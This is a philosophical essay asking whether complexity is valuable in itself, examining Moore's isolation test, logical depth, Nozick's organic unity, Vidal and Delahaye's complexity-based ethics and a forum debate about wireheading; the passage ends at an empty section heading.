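# Is Complexity Valuable in Itself, or Only a By-product of How Minds Are Built?

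## What it means to value complexity for its own sake

Value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and why, has long separated things that are good for their own sake from things that are good only because of what they lead to. Pleasure is the usual example of the first kind, and money of the second. Complexity is harder to place. People tend to rank a dog above a worm, a symphony above a doorbell, and a life full of different projects above one spent watching a wall. The preferred thing in each pair is more complex, but it is usually better in other ways too, so it is hard to tell whether people value the complexity itself.

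A thought experiment helps distinguish valuing complexity for its own sake from valuing it for other reasons. Suppose someone can create only one of two minds. Both would have equal welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for a being from its own side, but one would be far more complex. Is that a reason to prefer it?

Because the two minds have equal welfare, the comparison already counts any benefit a rich inner life brings to the mind that has it. If there is such a benefit, the simpler mind must have made up the difference somewhere else, perhaps by enjoying its few pleasures more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) distinguishes what is good for someone from what is good, full stop, using the example of a healthy villain, whose health is good for him though one might still deny that it is a good thing. The choice between the two minds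 is about whether complexity is good in the second sense.

### Four answers

Someone who values complexity for its own sake holds that it has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from anything it leads to. On this view, a more complex mind is better to create than a simpler one, even if nobody, including the mind itself, is better off for it.

Most everyday praise of complexity makes the weaker claim that complexity has instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it leads to. A complicated brain, for example, can plan, notice its own mistakes and enjoy chess. If two minds are equally well off, instrumental value gives a reason to pick the more complex one only if it will do some good for others that the simpler one won't. If neither mind will ever affect anyone else, there is no such reason.

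The constitutive claim is that complexity is part of what conscious life is, not merely a cause or sign of it. If so, nothing below some level of complexity can be conscious, just as a single note can't be a melody. Complexity would then matter a great deal in a choice between a mind and a thermostat, but much less in a choice between two minds that are both complex enough to be conscious. Both minds in the example must be, at least if only conscious beings have welfare. A stronger version of the claim holds that more complexity makes for more consciousness. To settle the choice between the two minds, it also needs the premise that more consciousness is better even when welfare is no higher.

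The by-product claim is that we prize complexity only because of how our minds were built, and that it is not a goal in itself. An animal that tires of repetition will explore and learn more, which would have helped our ancestors whether or not there is anything good about complexity. A person who recoils from a future where everyone enjoys the same experience forever can ask what exactly is wrong with it. They may find only a feeling that it looks too easy, and a suspicion that people who dislike easy things are partly trying to look impressive.

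Several of these answers can be true at once. Complexity might be necessary for consciousness and useful to those who have it, and our evolutionary past might also lead us to like it more than its value warrants. The intrinsic claim is compatible with the instrumental and constitutive claims, since something can be both good in itself and useful, but they don't support it. A necessary part of something good need not be good in itself, just as a good painting may need a canvas that has little value alone.

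The claim that complexity is intrinsically valuable conflicts with only part of the by-product claim. A defender of intrinsic value can accept that evolution gave us a taste for complicated things, just as it gave us our dislike of pain. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a reference page from a discussion site on reasoning and AI, natural selection turned its own pressures into psychological drives that now operate regardless of the purpose they once served. This applies to nearly everything people care about. The defender has to reject the step from the origin of the preference to the conclusion that complexity is not a goal in itself. That step is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief or preference loses its authority once we know where it came from. To work, it needs some reason why the origin of this preference discredits it when the origin of our concern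 about pain does not.

### The isolation test

One way to tell whether complexity is good in itself is to keep asking why it is good. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, one reaches something that "just is" good. If a complex mind is good because it can understand more or love in more ways, then its complexity is good because of something else. Anyone who holds that complexity is intrinsically valuable must be willing to say that it just is good, without giving a further reason.

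In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a more precise test: imagining a thing existing entirely by itself, "in absolute isolation", and judging whether its existence would be good. He used this isolation test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Moore thought it absurd that a hedonist has to rank a world containing only pleasure above one that also contains knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities, but very slightly less pleasure.

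To apply the test to complexity, we can compare two universes. One holds only an immensely intricate object that nobody sees, that feels nothing, and that will never do anything. The other holds only a pebble. Someone who thinks the first universe is better accepts the intrinsic claim in its widest form. Someone who disagrees may still think that complexity is good in minds. Testing that view requires a separate comparison between a universe that holds only a complex mind and one that holds only a simple, equally happy mind. This second comparison is the choice from the start of the section with the rest of the world removed.

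Moore (1922) later explained the idea behind the test in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*. A kind of value is intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, depends solely on the thing's own intrinsic nature. It follows that the same thing can't have more of this value in one setting than in another, and that two things that are exactly alike must have it to the same degree.

His example of a value that isn't intrinsic comes from evolution. If "better" just means "better fitted to survive", then whether one type of creature is better than another is objective but not intrinsic, because the ranking could reverse under other circumstances or laws of nature while the creatures stayed the same. Much of the praise for complexity fails to show intrinsic value for the same reason. A large brain that helps an animal survive on the savannah might use too much energy for it to survive on the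 sea floor, even if every neuron were the same.

The isolation test depends on the tastes of whoever applies it, and this weakness matters more for complexity than for most candidates for intrinsic value. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm built a definition on the test, which says roughly that a state of affairs is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness there is in the world. Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee showed in 1981 that the details did not hold up. Chisholm then moved to a version about attitudes, in which one contemplates the state as such, leaving out its circumstances and consequences, and considers what attitude towards it would be fitting. Both versions still need someone to imagine the state and judge it. A human being who compares the intricate object with the pebble has a brain that finds pebbles dull, and if the by-product claim is true, that brain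 will tend to favour the intricate object whether or not the object has any value. Isolation removes the consequences of complexity but not the judge's tastes. A preference for the intricate object is therefore some evidence for the intrinsic claim, but it is weaker evidence the more one accepts that the taste is a by-product.

### Several properties with one name

The word "complexity" covers several properties, and something can have one without another. Computer scientists have exact definitions for two of them. Both definitions apply to finite strings of 0s and 1s, which include any text, picture or recording stored on a computer.

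The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The string's logical depth, a notion that the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the time that program takes to run. Vidal and Delahaye compare the two in *Universal Ethics* because they want to base an ethics on logical depth, and the kinds of string they mention make the difference clear.

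A string of a million zeros has tiny Kolmogorov complexity because a program a few dozen characters long, "print 0 a million times", produces it. Its logical depth is also as low as it can be for a string of that length, because the program does almost nothing apart from the printing.

By contrast, a record of a million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no short program that produces it. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that short. With k = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024. For nearly every sequence of flips, then, the best available program is "print the following", followed by the whole sequence. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits, close to the maximum. But its logical depth is again minimal, because the program only copies out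 what it already contains.

The first million digits of π look about as patternless as the coin flips, but a short program can produce them. A formula for π and an instruction to stop after a million digits fit into a few hundred characters, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is low, not far above that of the zeros. However, with a simple textbook method, the number of steps needed to compute the digits grows roughly with the square of how many there are. A million digits take something like a trillion steps, compared with about a million for copying out the coin flips. Of the three strings, only the digits of π have much logical depth.

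People who value complexity for its own sake value organized complexity, which is rich structure that is neither repetitive nor random. Logical depth is one attempt to measure it. They can't mean Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a thing, because random noise would then be best. A record of coin flips would rank above a symphony that fills a file of the same size, since the symphony has repeats and regularities that allow a shorter description. Randomly rewiring a working brain would also make its description longer, so by this measure it would be an improvement. In an online discussion headed *complexity based moral values*, one participant grants that we don't consider something entirely random complex. A couple of replies later, someone complains about "an entirely different definition of complexity" and demands that the word be defined.

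Neither measure was made for minds. Integrated differentiation is closer to what people seem to admire in a mind. A mind is differentiated if it can be in many distinct states, and integrated if its parts affect one another so that each state belongs to the whole. A million unconnected light sensors can form an enormous number of patterns, but they are not a single system. If they are wired to switch on and off together, they become one system with only two states. A brain that is awake seems to be both differentiated and integrated.

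Variety means difference between minds, lives or experiences, not complexity within one of them. A million copies of one intricate mind would have plenty of complexity but no variety.

These differences limit what any one argument about complexity can establish. The constitutive claim is most naturally read as a claim about integrated differentiation, so proving it would give us no reason to care about the digits of π. Variety can't be an intrinsic property of a single mind. An exact copy of a mind has the same intrinsic nature as the original, so by Moore's rule it has the same intrinsic value, and if variety is good, the goodness must belong to the collection. Some philosophers would loosen this rule and allow that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, such as being the only one of its kind.

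### Complex values and complex outcomes

People also confuse the complexity of someone's values with the complexity of the world they would bring about. The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the difference with an imaginary alien who has all the values of a typical human being and one more, which he ranks far above the rest. He wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel intense pleasure and do nothing else. While he has no means of doing this, he lives much like anyone else, with friends and hobbies. If he had a machine powerful enough to carry out his wishes, he would make the universe rather simple, even though he has more values than we do.

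Wei Dai suspected that something similar might hold for human beings. We can have enough of most things we want, and only a few of our desires would keep growing if we had a galaxy's resources. Those few would shape most of the future. He added that this requires each value to count independently of the others. If the worth of pleasure depended on friendship, for example, friendship would have to spread along with it.

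A simple goal can also have complex results. The "goal" of leaving as many offspring as possible takes one line to state, and it produced the living world. Wolfram reports in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that simple computer programs can produce complex behaviour too.

A technical objection to this is that the best outcome for a simple goal may itself have a short description. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, a program can score each one against the goal and print the winner. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't exceed that of the goal plus that of the set of possible outcomes, plus a constant for the search procedure. So if the goal and the set of outcomes both have short descriptions, the best outcome does too. But the search may take an immense amount of computing, and an outcome that has a short description but takes a long computation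 to produce has high logical depth, so a simple goal can still lead to a world that is intricate in that sense.

Even so, a world can be complex without anyone having wanted it for its complexity. To fill the universe with orgasmium, the alien's machine would need starships, power stations and a great deal of engineering. If it could do the whole job at once by pressing a button, it would press the button and lose nothing it valued, because the engineering had only instrumental value.

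Writers on the design of AI use "complexity of value" to mean that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that no short rule captures everything we care about. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. He argues that the items don't reduce to one another and would not fit into a page of computer code. The thesis's name is misleading, because the thesis is about the length of the list, and a long list of values need not include complexity. Frankena's list includes harmony and novelty but not complexity.

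If anything, the thesis counts against those who think complexity is the only good. "Make as much organized complexity as possible" is a very short rule, and if no short rule captures what we value, this one doesn't either. A commenter on Arbital's *Complexity of value*, another copy of Yudkowsky's text, thought it more or less obvious that we aren't ready to commit to one exact statement of what we want. The only exception the commenter could see was "some sort of extropian complexity-maximizing view", after the Extropians, a futurist movement that prized the growth of order and intelligence. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to derive all human value from the compression of sensory information, and Yudkowsky counts this attempt among the failed reductions. A person who values complexity as one good among many can still accept the thesis.

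## Two theories that make structure itself the good

People who value complexity usually count it as one good among several, but two theories give structure a much larger role. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that nearly all intrinsic value consists in the unity of diverse material. Vidal and Delahaye later proposed basing ethics on organized complexity, measured by logical depth. On either theory, a person, a painting or a forest can be good for its own sake because of how its parts fit together, whether or not anyone feels anything.

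### Nozick's organic unity

Nozick calls the valuable property organic unity, the degree to which diverse material is unified. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) describes an earlier version of this idea in the Idealists Hegel and Bradley, who held that value arises whenever different elements form an organized whole.

Wang (2007) explains in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* that a thing's organic unity increases with the diversity of its material and with how tightly that material is unified, when the other factor is held constant. Nozick added that more diverse material is harder to unify to a given degree, so increasing diversity often reduces unity.

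A crystal is tightly unified but its parts are nearly all alike, while the contents of a rubbish tip are diverse but not unified. A living animal is both diverse and unified, so it has far more organic unity than either. Organic unity resembles integrated differentiation, except that Nozick looked for it in artworks, theories and societies as well as in minds. It also extends through time. A person unifies many organs and senses at any moment, and many stages of growth and ageing over a life. Wang points out that a sixty-second slice of the same person unifies much less, and so does the person's nose over a whole life.

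Nozick started from rankings he thought people already make and looked for the property that best explains them. He did not claim that this proved his theory. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), a blog post, collects his examples. In art, people prefer paintings that unify different forms, colours and themes to monotonous ones. In science, they prefer theories that explain more kinds of data. This is one reason to rank Newton's laws above Kepler's, which cover planets but not tides or falling apples. In biology, the animals we call higher are those whose functions and behaviour form complicated, tight patterns. That order matches Nozick's ranking of people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks.

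He made modest claims for the theory. According to Wang, he would have been more than happy if organic unity accounted for 90 percent of the variation in intrinsic value, and he thought even 60 percent would be a significant start. The theory can't settle whether Flaubert is better than Tolstoy. It often can't compare things from different realms either, because there may be no common measure of diversity for a symphony and a tree.

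The evidence for the rankings is thin. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that Nozick cited sources that agree with him but neither surveyed the fields nor dealt with contrary views. The blogger prefers films with simple storylines that provoke a lot of thought. Nozick's theory can accommodate such examples because he held that the diversity a work unifies needn't all be present in the work, as in a Picasso line drawing. But this makes the theory very hard to test, because almost any simple work that people admire can be said to unify a great deal that isn't in it.

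Even if organic unity matched the rankings perfectly, that would not show that organic unity is what matters. A dog has more of it than a worm, but it can probably also feel more, learn more and grow attached to others.

Nozick also argued that a good theory should explain why valuing valuable things is itself valuable. He answered that cherishing, celebrating or caring for something joins a person to it, which creates a further organic unity. Destroying something valuable breaks such a connection. This explains why loving a good thing is good, but an obsessive hatred can also tie someone closely to its object, so the theory needs an account of what makes things bad.

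For Nozick, disvalue is something that works against value and organic unity, not just a lack of unity. A rock has very little organic unity, but there is nothing bad about it, whereas a person who slashes a painting does something worse than failing to paint one.

### Moore's principle

Moore's principle is easy to confuse with Nozick's theory because Moore also used the term "organic unity". The principle is that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts would be worth in total if each existed alone. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful. It also gives an example from Moore, who thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have only minor value, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very good.

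Moore's principle concerns how values combine and leaves open which things have value, so someone could accept it and think unity worthless. For example, many people think that a man's pleasure in watching another man suffer makes the situation worse, even though pleasure is usually good, and they don't need a view about complexity to think so. But anyone who accepts Nozick's theory has a reason to accept Moore's principle. As Hurka notes, if two organic unities form a larger one, there is more unity than before, and so more value than the two had apart.

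Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, distinguishes two interpretations of the principle. Suppose that reading a poem without pleasure is worth 0, a mild pleasure alone is worth 2, and enjoying the poem is worth 10. On the holistic interpretation, which was Moore's, the parts keep their values of 0 and 2, and the other 8 belongs to the whole. On the second, which Hurka calls the conditionality or variability interpretation, parts can change value when they enter the whole, so reading the poem is now worth 8 and the pleasure is still worth 2. The total is 10 either way, and Hurka argues that the two interpretations can always agree on totals. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* still defends Moore's choice, partly on the ground that letting the values of parts vary multiplies values needlessly.

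Under this principle, someone could value complexity in minds without valuing it in an object nobody sees. Intricate structure might have no value on its own but still make an experience better when it is the structure of that experience.

This position may not need Moore's principle. Heathwood describes Michael Zimmerman's suggestion that a bare state of being pleased lacks enough detail to have any value, so it has no value of its own to add to a total. On this view, only a fuller state, such as being pleased by a particular fact, is good or bad. The complexity of an experience could then be one of the details that determine its value, along with its intensity and duration.

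### An ethics of organized complexity

Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any agent could use, including a robot or an extraterrestrial. They want to use it to explain why a symphony has value and to judge whether it would be bad to destroy a newly discovered planet full of life. They therefore look for a measure of value whose definition doesn't mention human beings.

Energy is a poor measure of complexity. Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the rate at which energy flows through a system, divided by the system's mass. But no energy flows through a painting, so its complexity would be zero on this measure. Energy is also a poor guide to computation, since the number of computations a machine can do per unit of energy has doubled about every year and a half since the 1960s. Another measure, "emergy", counts the solar energy that went into making a thing, but an aluminium ingot takes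 a lot of energy to make and isn't very complex.

Logical depth measures computing time instead, and Vidal and Delahaye infer from this that a thing has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. They also like Bennett's slow growth law, which implies that deep objects can't appear suddenly. This matches the history of life, where complex organisms came only after simpler ones.

Their ethics has three imperatives. The first is to preserve organized complexity, for example by protecting species and monuments or backing up data. Sometimes it is enough to preserve a function. We lose little when Galileo's telescope design falls out of use, they say, because better telescopes do the same job. The second is to augment organized complexity by making new things. The third is to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a piece creates complexity, and recording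 it makes it less likely to disappear. Founding a library helps the recording survive, and helping a government collect taxes for libraries supports the library. A library's security system may be simple, but the third imperative covers it because it has instrumental value, as does a stable climate.

### Five ways to add it up

The second imperative does not specify whose complexity to increase, or how to trade one thing's complexity against another's. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components C1, C2 and so on, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and list five possible goals. In the table below, LD stands for logical depth, and LD(C1 + C2) is the depth of the two components taken as a single object. The table uses invented numbers for three pairs: two unrelated things with depths 9 and 1, two unrelated things with depth 4 each, and two copies of one thing with depth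 4.

| Conception | What to maximize | 9 and 1 | 4 and 4, unrelated | 4 and 4, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | LD(C1 + C2) | about 10 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Additive | LD(C1) + LD(C2) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller depth | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Elitist | the larger depth | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Nashian | LD(C1) × LD(C2) | 9 | 16 | 16 |

The first pair is best on the global, additive and elitist conceptions, and worst on the other two. Only the global conception treats copies differently from unrelated things. The additive conception differs from it by rewarding copying. Vidal and Delahaye describe the additive conception as emphasizing an even distribution of complexity, but that isn't quite right, because depths of 9 and 1 have the same sum as depths of 5 and 5.

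They don't choose between the five goals. They say that each has arguments in its favour, and that any theory of value, including one that tells us to maximize happiness, faces the same choice. This is true, but their theory also has a problem with copies.

They give the rule for copies as LD(C1 + C2) ≈ LD(C1). Suppose the shortest program for a novel takes a trillion steps to produce the text, and copying it takes ten million more. A program that prints the novel twice then takes only 0.001% longer than one that prints it once. If one of the two copies burns, almost nothing is lost, but if the other burns too, the whole trillion steps' worth is gone. This is a sensible way to think about books, and it explains why a librarian cares more about the last copy than about one of a hundred.

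If we replace the books with two people who are exact copies of each other, living in identical rooms, a program that describes one needs only a short extra instruction to describe both. On the global conception, killing one of them therefore destroys almost no value. Yet a person who wanted to live has died, just as if the other had never existed.

The obvious way to count two identical people twice is to use the additive conception and treat each person as a component. Two identical books in one library still count about once, because the library is a single component. This gives the answers most of us want, but the definition of logical depth provides no reason to draw the lines around people rather than books. The natural reason is that each person has a life that can go well or badly for them, which is a reason about welfare. Whether a second identical life adds value is a further question,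 but logical depth is a poor basis for answering it because it doesn't distinguish people from books.

### The torture system

A torture system could have thousands of staff, a research department and procedures that respond to every reaction of every victim. It would unify diverse material tightly, and it could have taken decades to develop. If structure is what makes things good, such a system seems to be very good.

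Wang reports that Nozick, discussing concentration camps, distinguished an organic unity from a merely organized one. A camp is highly organized, but it exists to destroy organic unities, so it needn't be intrinsically valuable. Nozick also considered two ways of scoring the camp. He could grant that it has a kind of value but treat that value as negative, as evil. Or he could mark the camp down because it scores badly on goodness, which Wang thinks he preferred. This second option concedes a lot, because it relies on a separate standard of goodness, rather than organic unity, to condemn the camp.

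Nozick's distinction works best where an evil institution tears people and communities apart. Suppose instead that the torturers learn to cause agony while leaving their victims' memory, character and reasoning intact. There would be less disunity, but the agony would be just as bad. Hurka raises this objection to theories of organic unity in general. Pain often disrupts the body, but it isn't clear that pain itself is contrary to unity. He also asks whether a self can't be as unified around evil ends as around good ones. Nozick could reply that pain belongs to the 10 percent that organic unity doesn't explain, but then the exceptions to his theory include some of the worst things in the world.

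Vidal and Delahaye hold that hurting someone is bad because it damages that person's structural richness or makes them less effective. They don't discuss torture, but they do discuss murder and dictatorship. They argue that a murderer's own biological complexity doesn't settle how society should treat him, because he has destroyed organized complexity and endangers more of it. They would judge a dictatorship by how much complexity it will preserve and create. By that standard, totalitarian societies would be preferable if they did this better than democracies, though Vidal and Delahaye think they do it worse.

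They are probably right, but their case against the torture system depends on predicting its effects. If the system damaged no brains, frightened nobody outside its walls and produced a large body of research, their three imperatives would favour keeping it. They value happiness only as a means, because pleasure and pain evolved to help organisms survive and happy people tend to build more, which gives them no reason to count agony as bad when it does no damage.

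Wang tries to save Nozick's theory by dropping its claim that organic unity is the basic form of value. R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, distinguished the everyday rules people should live by from the critical thinking that selects those rules for their results. Wang suggests that "pursue organic unity" could be a good everyday rule, because people who believe it tend to visit art museums rather than build camps. This deals with the torture system, but it makes the pursuit of organic unity "purely instrumental", in Wang's words.

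### Structure that nobody experiences

Vidal and Delahaye give the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all payments in that currency, as an example of a link between logical depth and intrinsic value. They say the record's great depth makes it nearly impossible to falsify.

The blockchain is a strange example to choose. Being hard to falsify is useful to people who want to keep their money, so its value is clearly instrumental. To add a block of payments, computers guess numbers until one solves an arbitrary puzzle. This takes an enormous amount of computation, but hardly anyone would admire the resulting numbers as rich structure. If they make the record deep, depth isn't a very good measure of organized complexity. It is also hard to see what would be good about a universe that contained only the blockchain, with no one to pay or be paid.

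Vidal and Delahaye accept the general conclusion, and they list the value of deeply complex inanimate objects among the original results of their approach. They can support it with a thought experiment about novels. Many people would rather read an airport novel than a Nobel prize-winning one, but if they had to destroy the last copy of one, they might still keep the prize-winner. This suggests that we value some things beyond our own enjoyment of them. But anyone who imagines saving the last copy is likely to imagine future readers too. If no one will ever open either book again, the choice seems to matter much less.

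Nozick's theory also allows for value that nobody feels. He thought that being immoral makes a person's life less valuable, even if they never notice. But his theory can explain part of our reluctance to value unseen objects. A painting with a viewer belongs to a larger unity, which includes the relation between painter, painting and viewer. An unseen painting lacks the added value of that larger unity, but it keeps whatever organic unity it has on its own.

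One of his examples complicates this. The grooves of a record have the same structure as the music they store, but he said that the grooves needn't have much organic unity as a physical object. The relations between tones unify the music, while the corresponding relations between bits of plastic may not be "salient or significantly unifying". He therefore doesn't have to value a record as much as a concert. But if the relations are salient because a listener finds them so, the value of the music depends on a mind that can hear it, and structure alone is not the good.

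### The genius and the average person

If organized complexity is the measure of value, some people will have more value than others. Vidal and Delahaye admit that their ethics, strictly applied, would at first sight rank a genius above an average person. They reply that we generally assume that all human lives have equal value, that denying this would cause serious social and political difficulties, and that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and "global social efficiency".

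Equal rights might follow from the theory, but only indirectly. If democracies are better at producing art, science and diversity, as Vidal and Delahaye believe, and if democracy needs equal rights, then equal rights follow from the third imperative. That makes them a good policy for as long as those facts hold, but it does not give people equal value, which is the assumption Vidal and Delahaye set out to respect. Suppose a genius and an average person are drowning, only one can be saved, and no one will ever know how the rescuer chose. The social difficulties then disappear, and the theory again implies that the rescuer should save the genius.

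Nozick's theory has the same problem. Philosophical Disquisitions rejects the idea that some human lives are worth more than others but doubts that everyone is equally able to unify diverse elements. Nozick could reply that his rankings are rough and that he never claimed they would distinguish one person's value from another's. More importantly, he could point out that he didn't derive people's rights from their value. In his earlier book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rights limit what we may do to people however much good would result, so someone with less organic unity than a genius could have the same rights. Vidal and Delahaye can't easily give this second reply, because they want a single concept to support the whole of ethics.

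### Measuring depth

No program can compute the logical depth of every string. Finding a string's depth requires finding the shortest program that produces it, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect, yet people still use approximations of it, for example to filter spam. They hope for similar tools for logical depth.

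The comparison makes depth look slightly better than it is. Finding a shorter program for a string always brings the estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity down, closer to the true value, but it can move an estimate of depth sharply in either direction. Someone who didn't recognize the digits of π would take them for random and give them the lowest possible depth, then raise the estimate enormously on learning a short formula. An even shorter program could then lower or raise the estimate again, depending on whether it ran faster or slower. An object we think worthless could therefore turn out to be immensely valuable without having changed.

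This weakens one of the theory's attractions, its mathematical precision, but it doesn't refute the theory, because something can be good even if we can't measure it. Nozick's theory isn't mathematically precise. Wang reports the philosopher Simon Hailwood's complaint that Nozick never explains in enough detail how unity and diversity combine. Without that explanation, we can't say whether a loose but varied life has more organic unity than a narrow, tightly ordered one.

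Vidal and Delahaye themselves raise another difficulty, which is where to start the history when we assess the computational content of a human being. It could start with the person's birth, the parents' birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. They answer that the problem isn't specific to their approach, since emergy has it too. But they rejected emergy, and the problem still counts against their own theory even if another theory shares it.

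One problem is that Vidal and Delahaye conflate an object's logical depth with its history. By definition, logical depth depends only on the object's shortest program, not on how the object actually came about. A painting that took two years therefore has the same logical depth as an exact forgery that a machine made in an afternoon. Yet Vidal and Delahaye conclude that organized complexity measures the history of the steps that produced an object. If they mean the actual history, the painting and the forgery differ in value although they are exactly alike, which Moore's account of intrinsic value doesn't allow. If they stick to the definition, they don't have to decide when an object's history began, but they still have to decide what information the program is given at the start. For instance, a program given the human genome needs much less computation to produce a person than one that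 starts from nothing.

The choice matters for ordinary people as well as for exact copies. If the shortest description of a person, starting from nothing, has to pass through something like the whole of evolution, then most of that computation is the same for everyone. The global conception counts this shared part only once, so when one person among billions dies, only the small part unique to that person is lost. Vidal and Delahaye point out that each human being is unique and surely very deep, but uniqueness guarantees only that something is lost when a person dies. They use the same reasoning to explain why a member of an endangered species deserves more care than one of millions, which would count against individual human beings because our species is very common.

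### Describing what people value

Vidal and Delahaye suggest in passing a more cautious use for their theory. Organized complexity could serve as a descriptive value, which helps explain why people value certain things without telling them what to value. This version would be compatible with the by-product claim, since the preferences it describes might be a taste that evolution gave us.

The evidence for both theories supports this cautious version at least as well as the ambitious one. Nozick began with people's rankings, and Vidal and Delahaye defend their measure by showing how many existing values it recovers. Wang draws on a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that would explain some of the same facts. Other things being equal, Rawls held, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more the more complex the abilities are. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will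 usually prefer chess. Wang takes this as a claim about what motivates people, not about what is good. If it is true, people will be drawn to intricate things whether or not those things have intrinsic value. The principle explains how we value games and symphonies better than how we value animals. A preference for complex activities doesn't explain why we would save a dog before a worm, but the dog's ability to feel might.

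Organized complexity leaves out something important even as a description of what people value. People do not give a human life more weight for being more intricate, or at least most think they shouldn't. That is why Vidal and Delahaye had to appeal to democracy when their measure favoured geniuses.

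## A pill that makes pleasure depend on something complicated and arbitrary

If people value organized complexity, that should help explain the common dislike of wireheading, which means running an electric current through the brain's pleasure circuits so that someone feels good without doing anything. This dislike is puzzling if pleasure is good. A LessWrong user called Dmytry, who started the discussion *complexity based moral values*, thought the problem was that a wire, a resistor and a battery are too simple. He thought happiness seems good to us when complex stimuli produce it through complex brain circuits. The banality of wireheading, and of drugs that just produce pleasure, revolted him. He minded hallucinogens much less.

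Dmytry thought the same intuition appeared elsewhere. People are more reluctant to eat animals with more complex behaviour, and he took treaties against whaling as a sign of this. The intuition might also explain why torturing one person for a long time seems worse than giving each of an enormous number of people a speck of dust in the eye. If we add up the harms, enough specks must outweigh the torture. But one speck is much like another, so adding more barely raises a measure of complexity, and the torture of a conscious being could score higher on that measure however many specks there are.

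He called this a very rough idea, and he meant it to describe how people judge, not as a goal. Still, if people did care about the complexity of a pleasure's source for its own sake, that would be some support for the intrinsic claim.

### The offer

A critic replied that people want you to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple. Enjoying a work of art is a good reason to be happy, but counting the red cars and the black cars on your way to work and finding that the two numbers have a prime greatest common divisor is not. Dmytry objected that this condition is laughably simple compared with recognizing what is in a picture. Someone else said he had missed the point. The car example stood in for a truly complicated and arbitrary condition, which would take far too long to write down because English has short expressions only for the complicated things we care about.

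The discussion then turned to a pill that would make your happiness depend on a hash function, a rule that turns any input into a string of apparently random characters, so that a tiny change in the input alters the whole output. The function is far more complex than whatever determines your happiness now, and is unrelated to it. After taking the pill, you might be overjoyed to see three pigeons beside a blue door, but feel nothing if there were four, or when your daughter was born.

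If happiness were good because its source is complex, the pill would improve your life. But hardly anyone would take it, or think they were missing out by refusing. The critic concludes that we value particular things, such as friendship and music, which happen to be complex, and that we don't value happiness for the complexity of its source.

Dmytry answered that hash functions are simple to compute but hard to reverse, meaning it is hard to find an input that produces a given output. He said that if he spent his life breaking codes and was happy whenever he succeeded, people would respect that, even though his happiness would come from "really difficult nonsense". The critic replied that hash functions don't have to be simple, and that a very complex function chosen at random would look like an enormous hash function, not like the ability to recognize pictures.

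Dmytry could still object that a randomly chosen function isn't complex in the organized sense, and this does count against the pill as the critic described it. The pill could easily be changed, though, to make you happy whenever the number of steps you have taken in your life is the position of a seven in the digits of π. Those digits aren't random and have a great deal of logical depth, but the new pill is no more attractive.

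The codebreaker is a better reply, but the complexity in his case is in his activity and experience. He has to reason, remember and have ideas, and when he breaks a code he knows what he has done. Someone who has taken the pill does none of this. Her brain computes the function without her noticing, and she feels a burst of joy that she can't explain. For her, this is like wireheading with a very complicated switch. The pill therefore counts against valuing complexity in the causes of pleasure, but someone could still value it in an activity or an experience.

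The pill adds complexity, but it also takes away everything you enjoy now. Someone who thinks complexity is one good among many can refuse it because they would lose their pleasure in friends and music. A fairer test would leave your present pleasures alone and add one more. One pill would make you enjoy the sound of a bell, and another would make you enjoy whatever the arbitrary function picks out, just as much and as often. If a complex source made a pleasure better in itself, the second pill would be the better choice, but it is hard to think of any reason to prefer it.

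We can test wireheading in the same way. Suppose we replace the battery with a machine of a million parts that calculates an intricate pattern of pulses, and the pleasure feels the same. This would probably reassure few people who object to wireheading. They are more likely to mind that a person with the wire neglects everyone else, achieves nothing and learns nothing. A hot bath on a cold day is also a simple pleasure, and nobody finds it revolting. The bath and the current both give pleasure through complicated circuits in the brain, so pointing to those circuits would not help Dmytry distinguish the two.

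### A result, not a cause

Another commenter agreed that people value complex things but called the complexity "a result, not a cause", and compared it to consistency. If all your beliefs are true, they will be consistent, but if you set out to make them consistent, you may change a true one to fit a false one. Similarly, a person who looks after everything they love will probably have a complicated life, but starting a feud with the neighbours would also complicate their life without helping them look after what they love.

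Dmytry replied that consistency is extremely useful even apart from truth. Mathematics is a system of consistent beliefs, and we can use it to work out what follows if certain assumptions hold. This is a good defence of consistency as a means, but it doesn't make either consistency or complexity a goal. The comparison also makes the case for complexity look stronger than it is, because inconsistent beliefs must include at least one false belief, while enjoying something simple, such as cold water on a hot day, doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong.

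### How minds come to like complexity

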